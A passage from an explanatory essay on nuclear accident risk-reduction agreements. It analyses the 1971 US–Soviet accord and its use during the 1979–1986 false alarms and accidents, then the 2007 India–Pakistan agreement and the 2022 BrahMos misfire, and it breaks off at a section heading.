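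The agreement provides for no inspections, penalties, court or arbitrator. Neither party has to describe its safeguards to anyone. There was a case for not requiring this, since a detailed account of a lock might help somebody defeat it. But a government could, at much less risk, have described its rules for screening officers or confirmed that a second person must take part in every launch.

The agreement also does not restrict dangerous ways of keeping nuclear forces ready. Either side may fly bombers carrying nuclear weapons, give junior commanders the authority to fire, or plan to launch its missiles on warning, which makes every fault in its warning system more dangerous. The negotiators had argued about launch on warning, and Lambert recorded Smith as saying that it would "increase the risks of unwanted war between our two countries".

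### Three invented incidents

If fuel caught fire in an American missile silo on a quiet night, with the warhead still on the missile, the incident would be accidental. Whether it involved a possible detonation would depend on the warhead, and in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not always tell how a weapon would behave in an accident. It is harder to judge whether the fire could start a war. The American military reporting rules in *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents* use "Broken Arrow" for accidents with nuclear weapons "where a risk of nuclear war does not exist", and their first example is a nuclear detonation. If a detonation can be a Broken Arrow, officers would probably classify a silo fire as one too.

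On that judgment, Washington need not notify Moscow, but it may do so under Article 5, at least if "unexplained" means unexplained to the other side. If a Soviet satellite might register the flames as a launch, or if the fire breaks out during a crisis, the fire could create a risk of war. Washington must then notify Moscow immediately and make every effort to render the warhead harmless.

Suppose an American radar station reports a dozen objects coming over the Arctic, and six minutes later technicians trace them to a failed component. Article 3 is better read as requiring the United States to notify the Soviet Union, because for those six minutes the officers on duty see what look like unidentified objects and an obvious risk of war. Read literally, the article would not apply, since there are no objects to detect, but the officers do not know that at the time. The United States could hardly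 give notice in time, because even a very fast message would reach Moscow just before the alarm ended and would still need to be translated.

It is debatable whether the United States must report the false alarm once it is over. Moscow could argue that the duty arose when the objects appeared on the screen and that a later correction does not cancel it. Washington could reply that the purpose is to avert a war and that the danger has passed. Washington probably has the stronger argument and could treat a report as optional. But if American bomber crews had started their engines during the alarm, and Soviet intelligence might have noticed, Article 5 would arguably require Washington to avoid any further step that Moscow could misread. The obvious way to do that would be to explain what had happened.

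In the last case, an officer on a Soviet submarine tries to fire a missile without orders. He lacks something he needs to launch it, the missile stays in its tube, and the crew overpower him. The incident is plainly unauthorized. But if the safeguards stopped him well before the missile could fire, and nobody outside the submarine noticed, it is hard to argue that a detonation was possible or that the attempt could have led to war. Moscow therefore need not notify Washington. It may still choose to, but it would have to admit that one of its officers had tried to launch a nuclear missile without orders.

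If the missile had left the tube with a nuclear warhead, Article 2 would clearly have applied, and Moscow would have had to warn Washington and try to destroy the missile. Article 4 would not have applied, because nobody had planned the launch.

The United States could learn more about Soviet safeguards from a failed attempt at unauthorized use than from any other incident. The attempt would show that screening had missed a dangerous person and that the last barriers had worked. Yet the duty to report is weakest for such an attempt, because the negotiators tied it to the danger of war, not to how well the safeguards performed. Article 1 does little to help the United States, since the Soviet Union decides for itself whether the attempt calls for any improvement.

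### Whether Article 1 binds anyone

A sceptical lawyer could argue that Article 1 is nearly empty, because the phrase "as it deems necessary" might prevent a court from reviewing what a party does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that it could review American measures against Nicaragua under a security exception in a friendship treaty. In a passage quoted in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* (Schill 2011), the Court reasoned partly from the absence of wording found in the world trade agreement known as GATT, which exempts action that a state itself "considers necessary" for its security. This suggests that the Court might have decided differently if the treaty had included such wording, which is very close to the phrase in Article 1.

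Article 1 may be even weaker than the GATT clause, which leaves to the state's own judgment only an exception to otherwise fairly definite trade rules. Article 1 leaves the duty itself to the state's judgment, so it contains no definite rule.

The usual reply is that a state must still judge in good faith. Bin Cheng wrote in a classic work on the general principles of international law that good faith governs treaties "from the time of their formation to the time of their extinction". Schill treats good faith as a more deferential standard that still allows some review. International courts have since taken this approach. In Djibouti v. France (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted that France had very wide discretion to refuse legal assistance on security grounds, but held that it had to use that discretion in good faith.

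Good faith is a vague standard, so Briese and Schill (2009) looked for a firmer one in how courts in Commonwealth countries, the United States, France and Germany review officials' discretion. Applying this kind of review to Article 1 would probably mean checking whether a government had really considered its safeguards and had decided for reasons connected with safety, cost and readiness. A government would fail if it removed the locks from its missiles to frighten its rival, but it would pass if it honestly believed that its cheap and rather poor safeguards were sufficient.

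But someone has to apply the test, and they need to know the facts. The treaty in the French case required France to give reasons for a refusal, and the Court found that France had broken that separate duty. The 1971 agreement requires no reasons and names no court. Consultation under Article 7 is the nearest substitute, since each side can use it to ask the other about its safeguards. Buchheim thought that confidentiality had made the commission's exchanges more candid. Confidentiality also meant that a government with an embarrassing answer, or no answer, would not face public scrutiny.

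The public promise may still have some effect at home. An official who wants money for a new safeguard can cite it, and after an accident a leader would have to explain why the safeguards were so poor. However, the American delays of the 1970s suggest that the effect was not strong.

Legally, Article 1 forbids little more than bad faith, and the notification duties are firmer. American officials could use their own tracking data to prove that the Soviet Union had failed to announce a missile test in the direction of the United States, but to prove a breach of Article 1, they would need to know what Soviet leaders actually believed about their own safeguards.

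## The agreement in use: false alarms, accidents and later additions

Between 1979 and 1986, American computers gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of an American attack, a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, and a Soviet submarine sank in the Atlantic with its nuclear weapons. All of these incidents were close to the situations the 1971 agreement describes. There is no evidence that either government cited the agreement over any of them, and the submarine accident is the only one in which the government responsible clearly told the other without being asked.

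### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missile attacks, showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the best-known account, from a memoir by Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA. In Gates's account, William Odom, a military aide, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

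Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and may have combined two alarms. Odom himself had received a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October about a missile that seemed to come from a submarine off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. According to a memorandum to Carter published by the National Security Archive, the system automatically passed the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

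Only Article 3, on unidentified objects, could have required a notice, since the alarm did not involve a weapon. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies, reports that there were no objects and that every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. But some officers presumably believed the attack was real for part of that time, so on the more sensible reading, the article did apply very briefly.

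Washington even had a prewritten message available under the 1976 protocol on faster notices, which numbered six kinds of emergency. A government could send the word ATOM and the number over the hotline, and the other side would look up the full text in its own copy. In the copy kept by the U.S. Department of Defense, ATOM 111 stands for an accidental or unauthorized incident with a possible detonation, ATOM 222 for unidentified objects, and ATOM 333 for interference with warning systems. The full text of ATOM 222 includes a request for urgent clarification.

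There is no sign that anyone thought of sending the message. Officers who believed the attack was real would have had little reason to ask the attacker to explain it. Even an officer with doubts could reasonably have preferred to wait a few minutes, because Soviet commanders might have taken the message to mean that the Americans were about to retaliate.

Washington had plenty of time to explain after the alarm but did not volunteer anything to Moscow. The Dutch defence ministry got an explanation on 14 November because it expected a question in parliament. The Soviet leaders presumably read about the alarm in American newspapers. It is unclear whether their intelligence services had already noticed it.

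### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

On 13 November Dobrynin gave Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, a message to Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, which the National Security Archive has published in full. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such a thing. He was further troubled by press reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary, because they meant that the world could come to the brink without the president's knowledge. He wrote that errors in such matters must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

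He did not mention the 1971 agreement, and he was asking for much more than it requires. Article 1 leaves improvements to each government's own judgment and does not cover false alarms.

American officials argued for about three weeks over how to answer. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and that he wanted a sharp reply. He had some grounds for suspicion, because NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS had already published much the same complaint.

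Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He thought Americans would worry too if they heard of a similar Soviet alert. He asked why the United States had to be "so gratuitously snotty" and drafted an answer in which he called the Soviet concern understandable.

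Washington chose the sharper version. Its reply of 4 December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. A middle-ranking official delivered it to the Soviet embassy, although Brezhnev had written to Carter personally. On 19 December, a few days before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Soviets answered that they had not wanted a polemic and had written out of "profound and natural concern".

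The National Security Archive's summaries of these two later messages do not mention the 1971 agreement. The State Department's Office of the Historian's index to the official American documents on the Soviet Union for 1977–80 lists the agreement under one document, from early 1977, but not under the exchange over the false alarm. An indexer could have missed a passing mention, so this is good evidence, but not proof, that the exchange did not refer to the agreement.

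It is odd that Brezhnev left the agreement out. Accusing Washington of breaking its word would have strengthened his complaint, especially if Odom was right that the complaint was propaganda. Brezhnev's advisers may have thought that Article 3 did not apply to a computer error. They may also have preferred not to invoke a rule that applied to their own alarms.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig 2025) describes similar mistakes in Soviet warning systems. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated attack from China appeared as an alarm at the General Staff in Moscow. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.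 In March 1979 the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. Article 3 is limited to war between the two signatories, so it did not cover the supposed Chinese attack, but it arguably covered the 1979 mistake. Podvig does not mention any notice to Washington.

### The false alarms of June 1980

NORAD's commander reported in March 1980 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. On 3 June a NORAD computer began to introduce errors into its routine messages to other command posts. These messages normally reported that 000 missiles had been launched, but the computer replaced some of the zeros with twos, so officers read that 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position. A similar aircraft in the Pacific took off after officers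 had established that the alarm was false, and stayed in the air for several hours. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault set off the alarm again.

The Pentagon blamed the June 1980 false alarms at NORAD on a 46-cent chip. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

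People recognized the error because they did not depend on NORAD's computer alone. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers at the other command centres had two sets of displays. One showed NORAD's analysis of the data from all sensors, and the other showed data directly from the satellites and radars that look for submarine-launched missiles. On 3 June the sensors themselves were reporting nothing unusual.

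As before, newspapers reported the alerts within days, and Soviet officials raised the subject first. Gromyko spoke to the American ambassador, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor, about them. According to the National Security Archive, Muskie answered that the false signals would not create a "danger of war" because human judgment came between the signals and any response.

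Muskie may not have had the 1971 agreement in mind, but an American lawyer would have given the same reason for not sending a notice under Article 3. The reason is convenient, because if human judgment always removes the risk, no false alarm that people catch in time ever has to be reported. One that they do not catch could start a nuclear war that leaves nobody to complain.

Brown was more cautious in private. He warned Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, although he was sure that people would stop it before anyone did something irreversible. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers going on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Nine years after both governments had promised to maintain their safeguards,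 he apparently had little more information about the Soviet ones than McNamara had in 1963.

### The explosion at Damascus, Arkansas

On 18 September 1980 an airman servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Searchers found it intact, and the Pentagon reported no radioactive contamination in its summary of nuclear accidents.

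This was clearly an accident, and given Sandia's doubts about how warheads behave in accidents, it would have been hard to rule out a detonation during those eight hours. Article 2 also requires a risk of war, which is more doubtful. A Soviet satellite might have seen the fireball, but a single explosion on the ground in Arkansas does not look much like an attack on the Soviet Union.

The greater danger was probably on the American side. If the warhead had detonated, commanders elsewhere in the country might have suspected a Soviet weapon, at least until they learned where the explosion had happened. Article 2 would have required Washington to notify Moscow of a detonation. The actual accident probably did not require notice, and it is unclear whether Washington gave it anyway. Soviet diplomats could follow the accident in the American news.

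They could not expect the same of an accident at home. In September 1977 a crew in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast, damaged a nuclear-armed missile while loading it into a submarine. Podvig writes that the missile caught fire and exploded, and that the warhead landed undamaged in the water and was recovered. The two accidents were much alike, but the world heard about the American one immediately.

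### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites, south of Moscow, reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

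He also doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in that very tense autumn, and did not expect a real one to consist of a handful of missiles. The satellite system gave him another reason for doubt, since the military had formally accepted it for service only the previous December. A commission later concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult light.

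Podvig considers the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly often, and he has found no evidence that anyone there was considering action. At most, the General Staff would have asked the leadership for a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not give one. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

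His argument is persuasive, but it rests on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because there are almost no documents. It is stronger on what the procedures required than on what frightened people might have done.

The incident fits Article 3 at least as well as the American alarms do. During one of the worst periods of the Cold War, a missile warning system showed objects coming from the other party that its operators could not explain. Moscow could have sent ATOM 222 during the alarm or an explanation afterwards. Podvig mentions neither, and the earliest account he cites is from 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

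The Americans could not complain about Soviet false alarms because they did not know about them. Moscow heard about American false alarms within days from a free press and could protest, but the agreement did not give Washington any comparable source of information about Soviet ones.

### The loss of the submarine K-219

On 3 October 1986, fuel leaked into a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219, north of Bermuda, and caused an explosion. The National Security Archive (2016) puts the number of nuclear warheads on board at about 30. That figure is uncertain, since Podvig counts a total of 25 nuclear weapons on the three nuclear-armed submarines that the Soviet Union lost at sea.

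This time Moscow spoke first. Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, sent Ronald Reagan a message about the fire two hours before TASS reported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. The White House praised the quick notice and offered help. On 6 October, according to the transcript in the Soviet Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Gorbachev told his colleagues that the submarine had sunk at 11:03 that morning.

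If Gorbachev's assurances were right, Article 2 did not require the message, because no detonation was possible. The message fits better under Article 5, which makes such messages optional. But it is not known whether Gorbachev cited the agreement or used the hotline.

Gorbachev had several other reasons to write. The Soviet government had hurt itself badly that spring by staying silent about the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, immediately made the connection: "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The two leaders were about to meet in Reykjavik. The US Navy was bound to notice a burning submarine off Bermuda, so Gorbachev could not have kept it secret for long. A week before the explosion, the Soviet Union had also signed the international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, although reporting weapon accidents under it is voluntary.

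Gorbachev gave notice of the accident, as the negotiators of 1971 had hoped a leader would, but the agreement may have had very little influence on his decision. This was also the accident that was hardest to hide.

### What the later additions fixed

Neither side seems to have invoked the agreement in an incident, but they kept working on it. The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two countries had set up in 1972, negotiated the ATOM messages. These sped up communication because an officer could send a word and a number instead of drafting a text that someone in Moscow would have to translate.

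The protocol also has firmer language than Article 1. Each side must improve its arrangements for sending the messages "as necessary", whereas Article 1 says "as it deems necessary". The negotiators were apparently willing to accept a more objective duty for communications alone. The protocol seems to have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive, so outside critics could not have asked in 1979 why nobody had used it.

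In June 1985 the commission produced two "common understandings", one on the 1971 agreement and one on the treaty limiting missile defences. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported almost nothing about their contents. An unnamed American official said that the two sides had clarified some terms in the missile-defence treaty but that the understandings "break no new ground". If so, the understanding on the 1971 agreement settled at most some point of interpretation, and it is hard to say which.

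The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were more useful. Under a September 1987 agreement, each country set up a centre in its capital, and a facsimile link connected the two. The 1971 agreement had named no channel for less urgent messages. The centres provided one, staffed around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. They do not replace the hotline, and Russia Matters notes that the governments did not intend them to manage crises.

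The biggest gap was in the rules on missile launches, because Article 4 does not cover tests over a country's own territory or away from the other party. Other agreements did not fill this gap, as the background to Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but the warnings did not have to identify the danger as a missile. The second SALT treaty would have required notice of more launches from land, but it never came into force and did not cover missiles launched from submarines.

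In March 1980, American sensors detected Soviet missile launches from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that such launches were not unusual, but that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon and NORAD called an emergency conference before they could dismiss the threat. Article 4 probably did not oblige the Soviets to warn anyone if they had planned for the missile to come down somewhere harmless.

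The launch agreement of 31 May 1988 would have covered this case. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including tests over its own territory. The notice must state the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. To protect submarines, the negotiators allowed the launch area to be very rough, such as a quarter of an ocean. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one.

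A government that has received such a notice can recognize a test when its satellites detect one, but only if the notice reaches the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar operators apparently never received Norway's advance announcement of a large scientific rocket launch, and their system raised an alarm. The 1988 agreement did not apply because the rocket was Norwegian, but a notice from Washington could get lost in the same way.

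Reagan proposed such notices in 1982, but the two sides took six years to agree on them, although each could check them for itself. None of the additions changed Article 1 or required either side to report a false alarm once it was over.

### Whether Article 1 improved anyone's safeguards

American safeguards improved after the false alarms. NORAD got a separate computer for tests and special alarms that prompted officers to check incoming warnings. Under a new rule, no one could go beyond basic precautions until NORAD's commander had determined that the country was under attack. The command centres also set up a continuous telephone conference.

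There is little sign that Article 1 prompted any of these changes. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of money, even though the agreement had been in force for years. They changed their minds after two embarrassing false alarms, a senator's visit and heavy press coverage. Brzezinski had also been pressing for better command and warning systems since a trip to NORAD in August 1978, according to the Office of the Historian, and the false alarms added to the pressure. Most of the improvements were to warning systems, which Article 1, strictly speaking, does not cover. But if the promise had much influence on officials, some would probably have cited it when they asked for money, and the published documents don't show any of them doing so.

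Soviet safeguards were better than McNamara had guessed. Soviet bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons on board, so the Soviet Union had no crashes like those at Palomares and Thule. For years it stored most warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. When its engineers designed a new command system, they decided that an unauthorized launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They also made it physically impossible to carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leadership had given the preliminary command.

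But this work grew out of a review of nuclear strategy in the second half of the 1960s, before Semenov made his proposals in Vienna. Podvig traces it to a decision to rely on retaliating after an attack, which required orders to get through under the worst conditions and allowed the leaders to wait until they were sure. The Soviet leaders probably knew when they signed Article 1 that they were already doing what it required. Devices like the American coded locks may be an exception. Soviet weapons did not get them until "much later", in Podvig's words, so the agreement could have influenced their adoption.

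Both countries also made changes that arguably increased the risk. In the late 1970s American planners added an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thinks this weakened safeguards such as waiting for confirmation that the attack was real. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launching under attack too, although its leaders would still have waited for the first explosions. There is no sign that anyone in either government considered Article 1 an obstacle.

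The agreement's defenders could reply that it gave each side a chance to reassure the other, which might matter more than any particular lock. The Soviet Union had reassuring things to say about its command system, but according to Podvig, Moscow never tried to explain the system's basic principles to Washington. He doubts that the Americans would have believed the explanation, given how sceptically they received the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, explaining the preliminary command would have been directly relevant to Article 1 and would not have given away any codes.

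All this makes it more likely that both sides would have done about the same without the agreement, though better evidence could change that conclusion. The most useful find would be a budget request or an order, from either country, for a safeguard that officials had refused before but approved because of the 1971 promise. A mere mention of the agreement would prove less, since people who want money cite whatever helps. The commission's minutes might show whether either side ever asked about the other's safeguards and whether anything changed as a result. It would also help to know how much nuclear-armed states without such an agreement improved their safeguards in the same years. The Soviet archives matter most for these questions, but they are largely closed.

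### The agreement's present status

The two governments have cited the 1971 agreement in other agreements, though not in emergencies. They reaffirmed their obligations under it in the preamble to the 1988 launch agreement. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations in 1991. The latest public confirmation of the agreement's status is from January 2020, when Russia Matters listed it and the Risk Reduction Centers as in force.

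Relations have become much worse since then. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but its foreign ministry said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. This suggests that Russia still saw some value in the arrangements that grew out of the 1971 agreement. Neither government is known to have renounced the 1971 agreement, but Russia's statement does not confirm that it is in force in 2026.

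## India and Pakistan: the 2007 nuclear accidents agreement and the 2022 missile misfire

Other countries with nuclear weapons soon wanted promises like those in the 1971 agreement. By March 1972 France was seriously considering joining the agreement, and Britain had asked about joining. Washington opposed this. Sonnenfeldt (1972), an aide to Kissinger, reminded him in *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement* that the Americans had kept the agreement "deliberately and carefully bilateral".

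A message to the American ambassador in Paris, filed with the memo, explains why. Soviet negotiators had repeatedly tried to word the agreement so that other countries could join, and the Americans suspected a plan to isolate China, which was unlikely to join. They also doubted that allies in close contact needed such an agreement with each other. France was free to negotiate its own agreement with Moscow, and did so four years later.

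### The French and British versions

On 16 July 1976 Gromyko and the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, exchanged matching letters, which appear in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1977). The promise about safeguards almost copies Article 1 of the 1971 agreement but is slightly weaker, because each side is to maintain "and, possibly, improve" its arrangements. The notification duty has a different trigger, an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the explosion of a nuclear weapon and could seem likely to harm the other country, whether or not it might start a war. The letters omit the American and Soviet duties to report unidentified objects on warning systems, to announce missile tests and to try to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in an accident.

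A week before France and the Soviet Union exchanged letters, a British Foreign Office minister told parliament that the government would study the French agreement and then consider whether it wanted a similar one (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1976). Britain signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on 10 October 1977 (Hansard, 1978), which kept the central commitments of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. When an MP later asked how nuclear-armed countries would tell each other about an accidental release, a defence minister first mentioned the London–Moscow hotline, then said that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with Moscow (Hansard, 1984).

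### From Lahore to New Delhi

India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore, where their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum on 21 February. Each country committed to reducing the risk of accidental or unauthorized use of its own nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could cause fallout harmful to both or start a nuclear war between them. In a separate clause, they promised to give each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests.

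Fighting broke out at Kargil, in Kashmir, within months, and the two armies mobilized against each other again in 2001–02. The two governments made progress on turning the memorandum into binding agreements only after a peace process began in January 2004. They signed the agreement on missile tests in October 2005. They first discussed a draft agreement on nuclear accidents in April 2006, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of ‘accidental’ nuclear war* (2006).

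India and Pakistan signed the agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, exactly eight years after the Lahore memorandum. Days earlier, bombers had attacked the Samjhauta Express, a train that ran between the two countries, and killed 68 people. The foreign ministers still met on schedule, and Arab News' *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal* reports that India's minister presented this as proof of both countries' commitment to dialogue. It probably helped that the agreement required little of either side.

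*Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents* (2014), a study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, describes the fear that one side might mistake the other's accidental nuclear detonation for a deliberate attack. Because the two countries share a long land border, they would have very little time to correct the mistake.

### What the 2007 agreement requires

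Article 1 is plainly modelled on the American–Soviet text and has the same self-judging clause. Under the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, each party "shall maintain and improve, as it deems necessary", its existing measures, including "organizational and technical arrangements".

The 1971 measures were to guard against "accidental or unauthorized use", but the 2007 measures are to guard against "accidents related to nuclear weapons". The newer phrase is broader in one way, because a lorry fire that scatters plutonium is an accident even though nobody has used a weapon. But it doesn't cover an officer or thief who sets off a weapon on purpose. The Lahore memorandum had covered unauthorized use, so the negotiators had wording they could have reused. Perhaps neither government wanted to suggest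 in a treaty that it could lose control of its own forces. The preamble instead notes that both already have "Command and Control structures" to guard against accidents.

Article 2 of the 2007 agreement requires each party to notify the other immediately of an accident with its nuclear weapons that could cause fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides" or create a risk of nuclear war between them. Unlike Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, it applies even if there is no risk of detonation. A crash like the one at Palomares would have to be reported if it happened close enough to the border. The party responsible must then limit the radiological consequences, but it has no explicit duty to disarm or destroy the weapon, which the 1971 agreement does impose.

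A second paragraph narrows the duty again, and it is badly drafted. Parties need to report only accidents that may result in an "international transboundary release" that could matter for radiological safety "or have security implication for the other Party". Most of this language comes from the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments wrote with reactors in mind. It is unclear whether the accident or the release must have the "security implication". If an Indian nuclear missile flew into Pakistan by mistake and failed to explode, India would clearly have to report it under the first reading. Under the second, India might not have to, although Pakistan could well think that a war had begun. The first reading makes more sense, because otherwise the reference to nuclear war in the first paragraph would add very little.

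The 2007 agreement also has no counterpart to Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, which covers unidentified objects and interference with warning systems. Its own Article 3 applies only after an accident of the kind described in Article 2. It then requires each side to avoid being misinterpreted and, if the accident is likely to affect the other side, to send relevant information.

For urgent messages, the parties use the hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their armies' directors general of military operations. Neither may share what it learns with a third party without the other's consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned. This confidentiality should make it less embarrassing to report an accident.

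### Renewals and present status

Unlike the American–Soviet agreement, the Indian–Pakistani one lasts five years at a time. Both governments must agree to each extension, and either can withdraw on six months' written notice.

The first extension came out of talks in December 2011, when the two countries' nuclear experts met for the first time in four years, according to *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts* (2011) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It took effect on 21 February 2012. No such talks preceded the 2017 extension. Pakistan proposed it a few weeks before the deadline and India accepted in a diplomatic note, according to Dawn. The Pakistani foreign ministry announced the extension on 21 February, the day after the old term ran out.

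That extension covered 2017 to 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), so it ended on 20 February 2022. Neither government appears to have announced another. The agreement may have lapsed, since Pakistan announced both earlier extensions promptly, but the two governments could also have exchanged notes without publicity. Another extension for the usual five years would run until 20 February 2027. Without one, the agreement expired 17 days before an Indian missile landed in Pakistan.

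India and Pakistan have not replaced the 2007 agreement with anything stronger. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* counts four nuclear confidence-building measures between the two countries in forty years, and as of 2024 the accidents agreement was still the most recent.

### The misfire of 9 March 2022

Shortly before 7 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence operators detected a fast-moving object near Sirsa, in northern India. It first headed towards an Indian firing range in Rajasthan, then turned and crossed the border. It crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Pakistani Punjab, less than seven minutes after the operators first detected it, damaging some property but killing nobody.

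Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, gave this account at a press conference the next evening. He said the object was probably a missile, was unarmed, and had flown about 124 kilometres over Pakistan at 40,000 feet, an altitude airliners use. Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad to protest.

India did not comment until 11 March, two days after the launch, when its defence ministry announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused a missile to fire accidentally. The ministry expressed deep regret for the incident and relief that nobody had died, and said that the government had ordered a high-level inquiry. It did not name the missile, which was a BrahMos. India developed this supersonic cruise missile with Russia and describes it as a conventional weapon.

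There is no evidence that India used a hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistani officials complained that nobody had told them, and Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that India had not used the line between the two armies' operations chiefs. The line worked, and the same two officers had used it a year earlier to agree to restore a ceasefire in Kashmir. A call could hardly have reached the right person in Pakistan while the missile was in the air, but an Indian officer could have called within the hour to say that the launch was a mistake and no other missiles were coming.

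Pakistan objected to the delay, to the danger to aircraft and people on the ground, and to India's decision to investigate alone. On 12 March, Pakistan's foreign ministry demanded a joint investigation and published a list of questions. It asked how India prevented accidental launches, why the missile had not destroyed itself in flight, and whether India kept missiles ready to fire even during maintenance. It also asked whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. These were reasonable questions about safeguards, but Article 1 of the 2007 agreement would not have obliged India to answer them even if the agreement had applied.

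China's foreign ministry urged India and Pakistan to share information and set up a way to notify each other of such incidents. They already had two hotlines and had spent years negotiating agreements on notification.

India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament on 15 March that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such missiles. On 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that its inquiry had found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. The official explanation had changed from a technical malfunction to human error. One of the officers challenged the dismissal in court, where, according to Indian press reports, the air force said that the crew had left connectors attached that should have been disconnected. Pakistan rejected the inquiry's findings as inadequate and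 repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

India's response looks much like the American one after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. India found a fault and had its own reasons to correct it, but it gave Pakistan little information to judge the correction by. Dismissing three officers may have made other crews more careful, but it may also have taught them that admitting a mistake can end a career, which would make them less likely to report the next one promptly.

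### Why no agreement clearly covered it

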